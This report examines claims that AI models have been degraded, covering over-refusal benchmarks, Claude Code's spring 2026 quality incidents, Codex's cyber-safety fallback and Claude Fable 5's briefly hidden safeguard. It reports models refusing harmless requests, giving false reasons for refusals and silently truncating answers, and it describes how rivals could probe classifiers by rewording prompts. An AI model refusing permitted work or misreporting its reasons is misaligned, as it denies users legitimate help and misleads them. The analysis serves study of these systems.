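A model that refuses a test question usually gets no marks for it, so a refusal can look like a lack of ability. Testers of Claude Fable 5 ran into this problem. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how one of them, Vals AI, published a second set of scores that counted every refusal as a failure. To distinguish refusal from lack of ability, researchers have to measure both a model's ability and how often it refuses harmless requests.

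| Model | Safety training | Ability score, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | STAR-1 | 65.5 → 61.5 | 4.7% → 35.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SAVeR², safety and reasoning examples only | 65.5 → 64.8 | 4.7% → 47.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | ReSI | 83.8 → 86.9 | 4.0% → 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | ReSI | 87.4 → 88.4 | 3.6% → 1.6% |
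| Safin-1 | ReSI | 72.2 → 73.7 | 11.6% → 14.4% |
| Ministral 3 14B | ReSI | 71.2 → 66.2 | 4.0% → 6.8% |

The ability score is the average score on five tests for the first two rows and the GPQA score for the others. In the ReSI rows, anything short of full compliance counts as a refusal.

The difference is clearest in the second row, where the model could still solve almost as many problems as before but refused almost half of the harmless requests. Someone who used it for work might well call it "lobotomised", even though it was refusing things it could do. When Sun and colleagues added harmless requests to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3%, with a small loss of safety.

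These rates don't apply to everyday use because the tests consist largely of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. Developers send such requests more often than most people, but such requests are still a small part of ordinary programming.

### False positives in 2026

Current models differ widely in how often they refuse harmless requests, and the subject of the request matters at least as much as the model. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. In the ReSI study, the four open-weight models failed to comply fully with 1.2% to 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests after training.

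Refusal rates can be far higher in biology. For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. In one task, the model had to design a protein that binds to a harmless human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, or a bacterial toxin, depending on the version. They sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, in May 2026. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. In a smaller test with 12 of the harmless prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time.

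A model that refuses more often isn't necessarily better at recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues measured this ability by subtracting each model's refusal rate for the harmless versions from its rate for the most dangerous ones. A model that refused all the dangerous versions and none of the harmless ones would score 1. Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.79, although six models refused more often overall. Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the dangerous requests. Users who complained that the newer version had become stricter for no benefit would have been right about these prompts.

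But the researchers attribute the refusals mainly to filters in Anthropic's API, so the model's training probably had little to do with them. Of Anthropic's refusals, 99.8% fell under a single reason, "safety policy," which suggests that the refusals were a few standard messages. Rewording the system prompt changed the refusal rates of Anthropic's models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other companies' models in that test. A filter that blocks a biology question doesn't reduce the model's knowledge of biology.

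This also explains how a company can report few false positives while biologists encounter them constantly. For instance, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal for Fable 5 on subjects such as user wellbeing, but the model launched with nearly all biology blocked.

### Refusals that change without notice

Only repeated tests can show whether models are becoming stricter. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, asked models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages about social issues. They ran the test roughly every two weeks from July to September 2025. Copying a text takes little reasoning, so the results mostly reflect willingness rather than ability. GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 1.2%, which fits OpenAI's statement that the newer model would refuse less.

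Refusal rates for some subjects also changed without any announcement. Between 18 August and 1 September, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5 showed no such rise. In early September, GPT-5's rate for pages about abortion rose from 0% to 20%, and GPT-4.1's rate rose soon afterwards. These percentages are based on few pages, and the rise in GPT-5's rate came from two.

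The researchers checked the rise in GPT-4.1's refusals by repeating some requests 100 times. It openly refused to copy the page "Abortion" 88 times and avoided copying it the other 12 times, but it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers, so the increase was probably real. They can't tell whether OpenAI had changed a policy, adjusted a filter or altered the model for some other reason. GPT-4.1 also refused the page "Anti-abortion movements", which it had not refused before, 75 times out of 100, so a single test can easily miss this kind of behaviour.

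The models' stated reasons for refusing were often doubtful. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in about 70% of its refusals. It refused to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs partly for that reason, yet it had copied more than 380 longer articles. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licence allows copying. GPT-5 sometimes objected that it couldn't verify recent events, but it repeated other pages about recent events.

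These reasons are generated text and don't necessarily describe what caused the answer, as Sarkar argued about such explanations in general. They can still lead developers to the wrong theory. For example, a developer told that a text is too long may mistake a refusal for a lost ability to handle long documents.

The fall from 3.9% to 1.2% also leaves out requests that a model avoided without openly refusing. In some answers, the model summarised the page, removed the parts that a filter might flag, or agreed to repeat everything and then stopped partway. Dai and colleagues say newer models do this increasingly often. To a developer, an answer that stops halfway looks more like laziness or a fault than a restriction.

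### Warnings in place of refusals

Current models rarely refuse questions on some sensitive subjects. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (Yu, Knox and Wang, 2026), published in August, tested six models with questions about 400 books. Half the books had been challenged, meaning that people had tried to have them restricted in or removed from American schools and libraries. Only 30 of the 40,800 answers, or 0.07%, were refusals. Warnings such as "mature content" appeared in 44.6% of answers about the challenged books and 33.3% of answers about the others. Hedges such as "it depends" were also about 3 percentage points more common for the challenged books.

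Yu and colleagues describe this as a shift from refusal to warning. But they collected all the answers in February 2026, so their data show that warnings were far more common than refusals, not that warnings had replaced them. They also counted warnings by searching for keywords. The prompt with the largest gap, 19 points, asked why a book had been challenged, which is hard to answer accurately without words such as "explicit". Answers about the challenged books were about as long as answers about the other group. The warnings are not evidence that the models lost ability, though readers may find them tiresome.

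### Damage or narrower willingness

The belief that safety measures make models refuse more questions has much better support than the belief that they damage general ability. Researchers have shown that safety training can seriously damage ability and that careful training avoids most of the damage, but nobody has shown such damage in a current hosted model. Studies of refusals have included hosted products and found differences large enough for users to notice.

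A developer may ask a coding assistant for a function that counts failed logins and get one that miscounts them. The wrong total alone doesn't point to a safety measure. To test for one, the developer could ask several times for the same function with a subject that no filter would mistake for an attack, such as library visits. If the assistant reliably gets visits right but keeps miscounting failed logins, a safety measure is a plausible cause. If it gets both wrong equally often, the developer should look for other causes first.

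## Company reports on Claude Code, Codex and ChatGPT

Rewording a request can help a developer narrow down the cause of a bad answer, but only the provider can inspect its servers, prompts and filters. Providers sometimes do this after many users complain, and publish what they found. Readers can then compare what users believed at the time with the cause the provider stated.

### The complaints about Claude Code

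The best-documented case is Claude Code in spring 2026. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, wrote on GitHub that she could no longer trust Claude Code with complex engineering. According to VentureBeat (2026), her evidence came from the logs of 6,852 sessions, which contained 17,871 blocks of the model's reasoning and 234,760 tool calls (steps in which the model uses another program, for example to open a file). She estimated that Claude's reasoning had become much shallower since February. She also reported that, over the same period, it had increasingly stopped early, chosen the simplest fix, and edited files without reading the code around them.

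Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, thanked Laurenzo for the analysis but disputed its main conclusion. He said Anthropic had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users but had not reduced it, so her data could show a fall in reasoning that had not happened. He named two other changes that had probably affected users. Since 9 February, the Opus 4.6 model had set its own amount of reasoning for each task, and since early March, Claude Code had used medium reasoning effort by default. He also replied "This is false" to someone on X who accused Anthropic of secretly nerfing Claude Code.

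Some other circulating figures were weaker evidence than Laurenzo's. A post on X claimed that somebody had measured a 67% drop, and helped to popularise the phrase "AI shrinkflation" for paying the same price for a weaker product. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites tests by the security company Veracode in which the new Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks. But the much older Opus 4.1 had done so in 51%, so the result is not evidence of a decline.

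Users had some reason to suspect that Anthropic was saving computing power. On 26 March the company had announced that subscribers would use up their five-hour allowances faster on weekday mornings, Pacific time, because of growing demand. It expected about 7% of users to reach limits they would not have reached before. Nolan (2026) adds in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* that Claude had suffered several outages, and that OpenAI's revenue chief had written in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough computing capacity. A competitor's memo is weak evidence, but Anthropic later told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure. Anthropic had also just announced Mythos, a larger model that was more expensive to run. None of this shows that Anthropic had made Claude worse to save capacity, but it explains why the theory spread so easily.

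### The three causes Anthropic gave

In an explanation published on 23 April, Anthropic said that three separate changes had affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API, and that the model's weights had not changed.

The longest-lasting change was a deliberate one on 4 March, when Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes took so long to think that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much faster responses on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product and, according to Cherny, listed it in the public changelog. Many users still complained that the company had not drawn attention to it.

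Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April and called the reduction "the wrong tradeoff." The restoration may not have reached everyone that day, since the changelog entry, as VentureBeat describes it, covers business plans and API customers but does not mention individual subscribers.

On 26 March Anthropic introduced a fault while trying to reduce the processing needed to resume interrupted sessions. With each request, Claude Code normally sends the model the conversation so far, including the model's earlier reasoning. To avoid processing all of it again each time, Anthropic keeps a processed copy in a temporary store, called a cache, and discards it after a period without use. A user who returns after a long break therefore uses part of their allowance to have the old conversation processed again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) repeats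 an extreme example from Cherny, in which a single new message, sent after an hour's break in a conversation of 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), would use up a significant share of the user's allowance.

Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting it on every later turn, leaving only the most recent block. For example, a developer might ask for a function that counts failed logins for each day, and Claude might use the website's local time because the existing reports do. If the developer then takes a lunch break of more than an hour, Claude can still see the function afterwards but not why it chose local time. It may mistake that choice for an error, change the time zone and miscount the attempts around midnight. Users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices, as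 one would expect from this bug. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

The last change was a length limit. Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, which helps it with hard problems but uses more tokens. When Anthropic released the model on 16 April, it added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Engineers later removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did, and one test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. It did not name the test or give its size, so outsiders cannot judge how certain the figure is.

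Anthropic's internal checks missed the cache fault for several reasons. Many staff used a different version of Claude Code from the public one. An experiment on Anthropic's own servers made the fault harder to reproduce, and a change in how the program displayed reasoning suppressed it in most sessions. The fault also appeared only after an hour's break, which few tests include. The code had passed human and automated reviews, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. When Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer, with more of the surrounding code than usual, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

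Anthropic tried the length limit internally for several weeks and released it because its tests, which were too narrow, had shown no loss. Testing of the lower reasoning effort had shown a small loss, which Anthropic accepted. The company seems to have misjudged how much users would mind.

### How far Claude Code's users were right

Users were right that Claude Code had got worse. Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems", though he added that the models themselves were not the cause. Whether "nerfed" is the right word depends partly on what Anthropic intended. Anthropic chose to make all three changes, but it expected only the lower reasoning effort to reduce quality, and that was also the only change it had told users about.

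The suspicion about cost is harder to dismiss. Each change would have reduced the text that the model had to process or write, if it had worked as intended. Anthropic said this would benefit users, who would wait less and reach their limits less often. But subscribers pay a fixed fee, so shorter answers also save the company money. InfoQ quotes a Hacker News commenter who suspected that Anthropic wanted to spend as little as possible on idle sessions and that "latency" was "a convenient excuse". Anthropic could have had both motives, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

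The cache fault does not fit the cost theory well. The deletions kept changing the conversation, so it no longer matched the stored copy and the servers had to reprocess more text. A company trying to save computing power is unlikely to have done this on purpose. Anthropic denied a connection to Mythos, and its account of the three changes contains no evidence of one.

The dates also leave part of Laurenzo's complaint unexplained. InfoQ concluded that the symptoms she described closely match the three causes, but she posted two weeks before the length limit came in and only a week after the cache fault began, and her data showed a decline starting in February. The lower reasoning effort could explain much of the decline in March but none of it in February. Some of the earlier decline may have come from hiding the reasoning, as Cherny argued. It could also have come from the setting that let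 Opus 4.6 decide how much to reason, which Cherny had mentioned in his reply to her but Anthropic left out of its 23 April report. A commenter replying to Cherny on Hacker News took him to be admitting that this setting gave some tasks too little reasoning, and asked why he had not also said so on GitHub.

Going by Anthropic's dates, none of the three problems was active between 10 and 16 April. Screenshots of Laurenzo's post spread on X on 11 April, the flawed BridgeBench comparison appeared on the 12th, and Fortune reported the backlash on the 14th. Some people were describing earlier weeks. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a research manager at Microsoft, wrote that Claude had been sloppy over the previous two weeks, even at maximum effort. The fault in the cache could explain that, but the lower default could not. Others may have been noticing ordinary mistakes that they would have ignored before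 the controversy. A researcher who dated the problem by the busiest days on social media could easily have picked the only days when none of the three was active, unless individual subscribers were still on medium effort.

Anthropic's explanation did not end the suspicion. Its representatives had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to Nolan, and several users said the company had "gaslit" them. One wrote that Claude Code had still been barely usable in the past couple of days and that they did not trust Anthropic to have fixed everything. By Anthropic's account, all three problems were over by then, but the cache fix came in a new version of the program, so a developer who had not updated could still have had the fault. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) argues that developers need information during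 an incident and that a detailed explanation weeks later is not enough.

Anthropic had published a similar account in September 2025, but those faults were in the systems that run the models. One fault lasted from 5 August to 4 September and another from 26 August to 5 September, according to Anthropic's incident log. The systems sent requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and chose lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. These faults also affected the API, so a developer who compared Claude Code with the API in 2025 could have found both unreliable, whereas the same comparison in April 2026 would have pointed to a problem in the coding product.

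Anthropic's denials also changed slightly. In 2025, it wrote that it never reduces model quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted in Willison, 2025). In April 2026 it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models." Lowering the default effort makes the product's answers worse without changing the model, so the later denial can be literally true and paying users can still feel misled.

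### The fallback in Codex

In February 2026, a user of OpenAI's Codex noticed a change that, unlike any of the Claude Code changes, was made for safety reasons. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February as the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. A model at that level could automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or find and exploit important vulnerabilities without human help. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence that the model was this capable but could not rule it out, so it was applying the safeguards as a precaution.

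One of those safeguards is a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier flags requests and answers related to cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then rates how dangerous they are. Teaching and ordinary defensive work are rated low risk. Complex exploitation techniques and large-scale scanning are rated high-risk "dual use", because defenders and attackers both need them. Working malware and stolen passwords are rated harmful. OpenAI can use the rating to block an answer, send the request to a less capable model, or count it against the user's account.

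OpenAI set this monitor to catch as many dangerous requests as possible, and acknowledged that it would sometimes stop low-risk work by mistake. In a deliberately difficult test, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the prompts it should have flagged, but 62.9% of the prompts it flagged were false positives. It caught 88.8% of the answers it should have flagged, but about three in four of the answers it flagged were false positives.

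These figures do not apply to ordinary use, where most requests are much easier to judge. But dangerous requests are also much rarer there, which makes false positives a larger share of the flags. Even a monitor that judges almost every request correctly can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 10 in every 10,000 requests are dangerous, and the monitor catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it flags about 58 requests, of which 50 are harmless.

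On 12 February, a developer on OpenAI's Pro plan had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning. In the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and felt very different, according to the developer's post in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?*. The logs listed the responding model as a December 2025 version of GPT-5.2.

The log was much better evidence of a switch than the loss of speed. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user complained that GPT-5.3-Codex itself was about three times slower than the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex. Someone who judged only by speed could have suspected a switch when none had happened.

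Developers who suspected a secret swap were therefore right about the swap, but it was only partly secret. A week earlier, OpenAI had written in the system card that it would send "some high-risk traffic to a less capable model". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) also warned developers doing security work that the safeguards might affect them while the company adjusted its classifiers. But developers saw no notice on screen when the switch happened, and few people read a system card before they start work. Anthropic later also used a system card to disclose a hidden safeguard, in Claude Fable 5.

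The monitor seems to have flagged some of the affected users by mistake. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, a commenter wrote that a bug at OpenAI had wrongly flagged some users for cyber abuse and that the company appeared to have fixed it. The commenter did not say how many users the bug affected. Another commenter called handing a paid request to a worse model without consent "stealing".

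OpenAI required legitimate users who often used the high-risk abilities to verify their identity to keep access, and companies could apply for a whole team. A user in the thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* pasted a passage, apparently from OpenAI, with instructions for regaining access this way and a promise that all versions of Codex would notify people when the company was rerouting them. API customers were to get an error message instead, so they would have noticed the safeguard when a subscriber would not.

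A later note in the thread says that the problem came back for the developer who had found the switch, even though the developer had passed verification. Other users could not tell what to avoid. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a developer of ordinary business software describes receiving a warning that did not identify the prompt or the rule it had broken. The developer's work included login systems, backups and data exports, which can look like an attacker's work to someone who sees only part of the code.

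OpenAI later introduced the notice that offers users a faster model. On a help page for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says that Codex will not silently switch models through this control, and that repeated flags can lead to temporary checks on every request from an account, including those unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. A developer could therefore find Codex slow on Tuesday because of a security task on Monday. The theory that "my account is flagged", which seems to be rare on forums, is sometimes correct.

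### ChatGPT after the suicides

In September 2025, many ChatGPT users blamed safety measures for what they saw as a general decline. Futurism's *Users Are Saying ChatGPT Has Been Lobotomized by a Secret New Update* collected complaints from Reddit. In one, a person asked about a hot spot on their arm, and ChatGPT told them they were dying. Some users connected such answers with the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT extensively before he took his own life, and whose family was suing OpenAI. One wrote that the model was "compensating for restrictions, not reasoning better." These appear to have been ordinary users, and their complaints were not about code.

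OpenAI had indeed announced changes that month. It planned to detect users under 18 and give them a version of ChatGPT with stricter rules, and it introduced parental controls. It also said it would route some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. After users noticed switches in late September, the company confirmed that it was testing this routing. It said that the switch applied to single messages and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

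This is a fallback in that a different model answers, but the replacement was not necessarily weaker. OpenAI said it aimed to provide a more careful answer. A user who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth could still find a more careful model a worse companion, and no notice explained the change of tone.

The theory was therefore right that a safety measure existed and that it was connected with the suicides. This does not show that the measure caused the other complaints. Futurism's other examples of poor answers include invented legal cases and confusion about a seahorse emoji, but language models had made up facts long before September. Nobody in the article compared answers to the same questions before and after the change, or showed that a different model had written the bad answers.

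The uncertainty also led people to invent tests. One user considered asking ChatGPT whether Santa exists to find out if it was in "child mode", then worried that the question itself might trigger the mode. The answer would have been poor evidence, because a model can say Santa exists to an adult who seems to be playing along, or tell a teenager that he doesn't.

### Providers reporting on themselves

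The table sets out the six changes for which a provider has given a cause.

| Change | Did the service change? | Was safety the reason? | Did the provider disclose it? | Who found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude server faults, August 2025 | Yes, by accident | No | In September, after complaints | Users noticed; Anthropic traced the faults |
| Claude Code's lower effort, March 2026 | Yes, deliberately | No, speed and token use | At the time, but many users missed it | Anthropic announced it; users noticed the effect |
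| Claude Code's deleted reasoning, March 2026 | Yes, through a bug | No | On 23 April, after the fix | Users noticed; Anthropic traced the bug |
| Claude Code's length limit, April 2026 | Yes, with an unexpected loss of quality | No, shorter answers | On 23 April, after the reversal | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| Codex fallback, February 2026 | Yes, for flagged requests | Yes | In the system card, but not at the moment of the switch | A developer, in the logs |
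| ChatGPT routing, September 2025 | Yes, for sensitive messages; a general decline is unproven | Yes | In an announcement, and in the chat if the user asked | Users noticed; OpenAI confirmed it |

Safety was the reason for two of the six changes. In both cases, the provider sent certain requests to a different model and did not alter the model the user had chosen. This restriction can ruin hours of work, but it is not what people usually mean when they say that safety measures have "lobotomised" a model.

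The table mostly covers complaints that had a real cause, because a provider that investigates a complaint and finds nothing has little to publish. It therefore doesn't show that complaints are nearly always right. In June 2026, a developer wrote in *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches* (2026) that GPT-5.4 had suddenly become hard to control, while the newer GPT-5.5 followed instructions well. The developer suggested a regression, a routing problem or some other change in the model, and admitted to an impression that OpenAI was pushing users towards a more expensive model. Complaints like this are much more common than incident reports, and there is no way to count how many are correct.

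Anthropic's admissions are fairly believable, because it had little to gain from inventing a bug that made its engineers look careless. Its statements about motive deserve less weight, because customers would have been angrier about a plan to save money than about a frozen screen. OpenAI's statements about motive also deserve less weight, because it has a good reason to describe a switch to another model as a safety measure. But its system card described the mechanism in detail before the complaint, so OpenAI did not make up the explanation afterwards.

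Outsiders can check some of the facts by reading a changelog, looking for a model's name in the logs or comparing the coding product with the API, but these checks can go wrong. InfoQ reports that a Reddit user "confirmed" that Anthropic's length limit was still in the system prompt after the company had withdrawn it. But the user quoted an instruction to be "short and concise", not the 25-word limit, so Anthropic may have removed exactly what it said it had.

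Anthropic's report of 23 April may be accurate, but it leaves out two practices that users reported. Some users found that Claude Code was giving parts of their tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, which they could see only in the detailed logs. In an automated process, a mistake by the cheaper model might go unnoticed for several steps. Another user analysed almost 120,000 API calls and concluded that in early March Anthropic had shortened the life of some cached conversations from an hour to five minutes, which made long sessions use up allowances faster. According to VentureBeat, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic confirmed the change but said it was intentional and not a regression, because keeping a cached copy for an hour costs more at the start and saves money only if the user returns to it often enough.

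## Claude Fable 5 and the hidden limit on AI development work

When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, developers noticed the bad answers weeks before they learned the causes. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and this time people learned of a restriction before most of them had used the model much. Within hours, they found a passage in the system card in which Anthropic said it would sometimes weaken the model's answers without telling the user. Users had been accusing providers of doing this for years.

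### Three visible safeguards and a hidden one

Claude Fable 5 is a restricted version of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the two models have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards.

Three of the limits were visible from the start. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said its new classifiers would look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. If a classifier detected one of these subjects, the older Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead and the user would see a notice. Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than ideal, but in its early data, more than 95% of sessions never fell back to Opus 4.8.

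Developers doing some kinds of work could expect more fallbacks than that. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks that a model carries out by typing commands, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts set off a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is small enough to be partly chance, but one would expect Fable 5 to score lower when Opus 4.8 finishes some of its attempts. On SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks come from real software projects, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Mythos 5 scored 80.3%.

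The fourth safeguard appeared only in the system card, on page 13 of 319. It covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were building pretraining pipelines, building infrastructure for training a model across many machines, and designing machine learning chips. Fable 5 would still answer these requests rather than hand them to another model, but Anthropic would make it less effective without notifying the user. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the release, reproduces the original wording in full.

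Anthropic named three ways of doing this. One was to modify the prompt, the text the model receives. Another was to use a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in some direction. The third was to train a small correction to the model's weights with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, such as LoRA. None of these replaces the model, so a developer who checked the logs for another model's name, as a Codex user had done in February, would presumably have found nothing unusual.

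Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its main stated reason was that it might help other companies more quickly build AI systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards." It said it was unsure how severe this risk was, but had acted because recent models could accelerate their own development. Anthropic's terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but a contract mainly restrains customers who intend to follow it, and Anthropic wanted to avoid helping those most willing to break it.

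Elsewhere in the system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's senior researchers and had not doubled its pace of progress. The concern was therefore about giving rivals a very useful assistant, not a model that could do the research by itself. This makes the commercial benefit to Anthropic harder to ignore, though a company can worry about both safety and its competitors.

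The launch announcement did not mention the fourth safeguard. Its promise that "Users will be informed whenever this occurs" was true of the three subjects it listed. Anyone who read only the announcement would reasonably have concluded that Fable 5 had no hidden limits.

### The backlash

Jonathon Ready, a developer who runs a small travel app, helped spread the news with *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, in which he wrote, "Claude can now be silently nerfed" (Ready, 2026). Developers usually guess about such limits, but Anthropic had said in advance that it would weaken some answers on purpose.

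Ready had trained two small models for the app's search function, but he was not building a frontier model. He argued that ordinary companies now do work that only AI laboratories did five years ago, so nobody could say where "frontier" development began. If Claude gave him bad advice about one of his models, he wrote, he would not know whether it had misunderstood, the problem had no solution, or a hidden policy had interfered.

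Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, was angrier. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes him calling it "appalling" to lose access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". His post in the newsletter Interconnects, *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, is more measured. He found the visible filters for cybersecurity and biology frustrating but accepted that Anthropic had the right to impose them. He asked why the company had not used the same kind of filter for AI research, and suspected it was protecting its market position. He said he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his own work, and concluded that people need open models they can modify and control.

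Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the episode would damage the case for AI safety in general. He wrote that it "massively and profoundly raises the status of the argument" that companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopolistic behaviour. Ball expected people to doubt what AI companies say about danger, which is a broader distrust than Ready's doubt about the answers he would get from one model.

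Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic had exempted itself from the limit. In a thread that Willison (2026) quotes, Howard argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, so that the frontier would stay where it was. Anthropic had instead kept the model for its own research and limited other people's, which he said would advance the frontier and give Anthropic power over everyone else. This argument has a gap, because rivals using the best model could overtake its maker and advance the frontier themselves. Howard was arguing that Anthropic's policy did not follow from its stated worry, and he said that he didn't want to slow this research down at all.

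Some commentators defended the restriction but not the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, said Anthropic could legitimately keep others from using the model to build frontier models, even if the motive was partly competitive, but called hiding the limit a serious mistake.

These people were all reacting to the text of the system card, and none of those quoted here showed that the safeguard had weakened a specific answer. They are also prominent and unusually close to the kind of work Anthropic was restricting, so they may not be typical developers.

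### The reversal

Anthropic backed down late on 10 June, the day after the release, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Requests about frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as requests about cybersecurity and biology did. The API would give developers a reason for the refusal. Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", a phrase it had also used in April about Claude Code's reasoning effort.

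On 11 June Anthropic replaced the passage in the system card and recorded the change in a list of corrections. At about the same time, US export controls forced the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 until 1 July, as Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. The hidden safeguard was therefore in use for a few days at most.

The reversal dealt with the secrecy, but Howard's objection still applied, since Anthropic could use its best model for frontier research and its customers could not. Willison welcomed the change but thought dropping the restriction altogether would have been much better.

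### The case for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic said it hid the limit because visible safeguards "can be probed" and invisible ones "can be targeted more narrowly", as quoted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

If a classifier shows a notice whenever it blocks a request about training large models, a rival can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. To withstand this, the classifier also has to block many harmless requests that resemble the ones Anthropic is worried about. Without a notice, the rival learns much less from rewording, so Anthropic can block a smaller range of requests. The company said this had allowed it to release Fable 5 quickly, with very few false positives.

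Research on jailbreaks offers some support for this. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points to an automated method, published by the UK AI Security Institute, that improves its prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. A search like that needs a clear signal of success or failure, and a slightly worse answer or a small bug in the code is a much less clear one.

The same essay asks why, if secrecy works so well, Anthropic did not also use it for cyberattacks and biological weapons, which seem more dangerous. Anthropic may prefer that Fable 5 not answer questions about weapons at all, because even a weakened reply might help an attacker. A quietly weakened reply could also do harm if a doctor or security engineer relied on it. But bad advice about a training pipeline can be expensive too, and its recipients may have done nothing wrong.

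It is also uncertain whether secrecy would have stopped serious rivals. One commenter on the essay predicted that Chinese laboratories would recognise the weakened answers within a few hours and then treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because someone who has never seen the unrestricted model has nothing to compare its answers with. A large laboratory could get around that problem, at least partly, by giving Fable 5 a few hundred training tasks that its own engineers had already solved and checking whether the model did worse on them than its other abilities would suggest. An independent developer with one pipeline can't do that. The first commenter compared the safeguard to shadowbanning on social media, which in their view fools ordinary people more easily than determined opponents.

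### The case against it

A visible notice lets people report mistakes. On 10 June, the Understanding AI writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and the system switched to Opus 4.8. Because of the notice, the writer knew that a biology filter had caused the switch, and could publish the exchange as an example of a false positive. Soon afterwards, Fable 5 answered the question normally. If the safeguard had been hidden, the writer would have received a definition of protein and probably thought no more about it.

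*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits complaints of this kind with making Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. Under a hidden safeguard, Anthropic would lose those complaints and much of the pressure to improve. The company could also extend the safeguard to more subjects, and outsiders who noticed the model getting worse at something could not tell a wider restriction from an ordinary regression.

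The safeguard posed a particular problem for AI safety researchers, because much of their work involves training models or examining their internals, which can look very similar to frontier development. The essay's author spoke to many friends in the field during the first day. Almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, and they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. These were informal conversations among people who know one another, held before anyone had much experience with the model. Their reluctance still makes sense, because a researcher can work around a tool that refuses, but one that may be giving deliberately weak help could spoil weeks of experiments.

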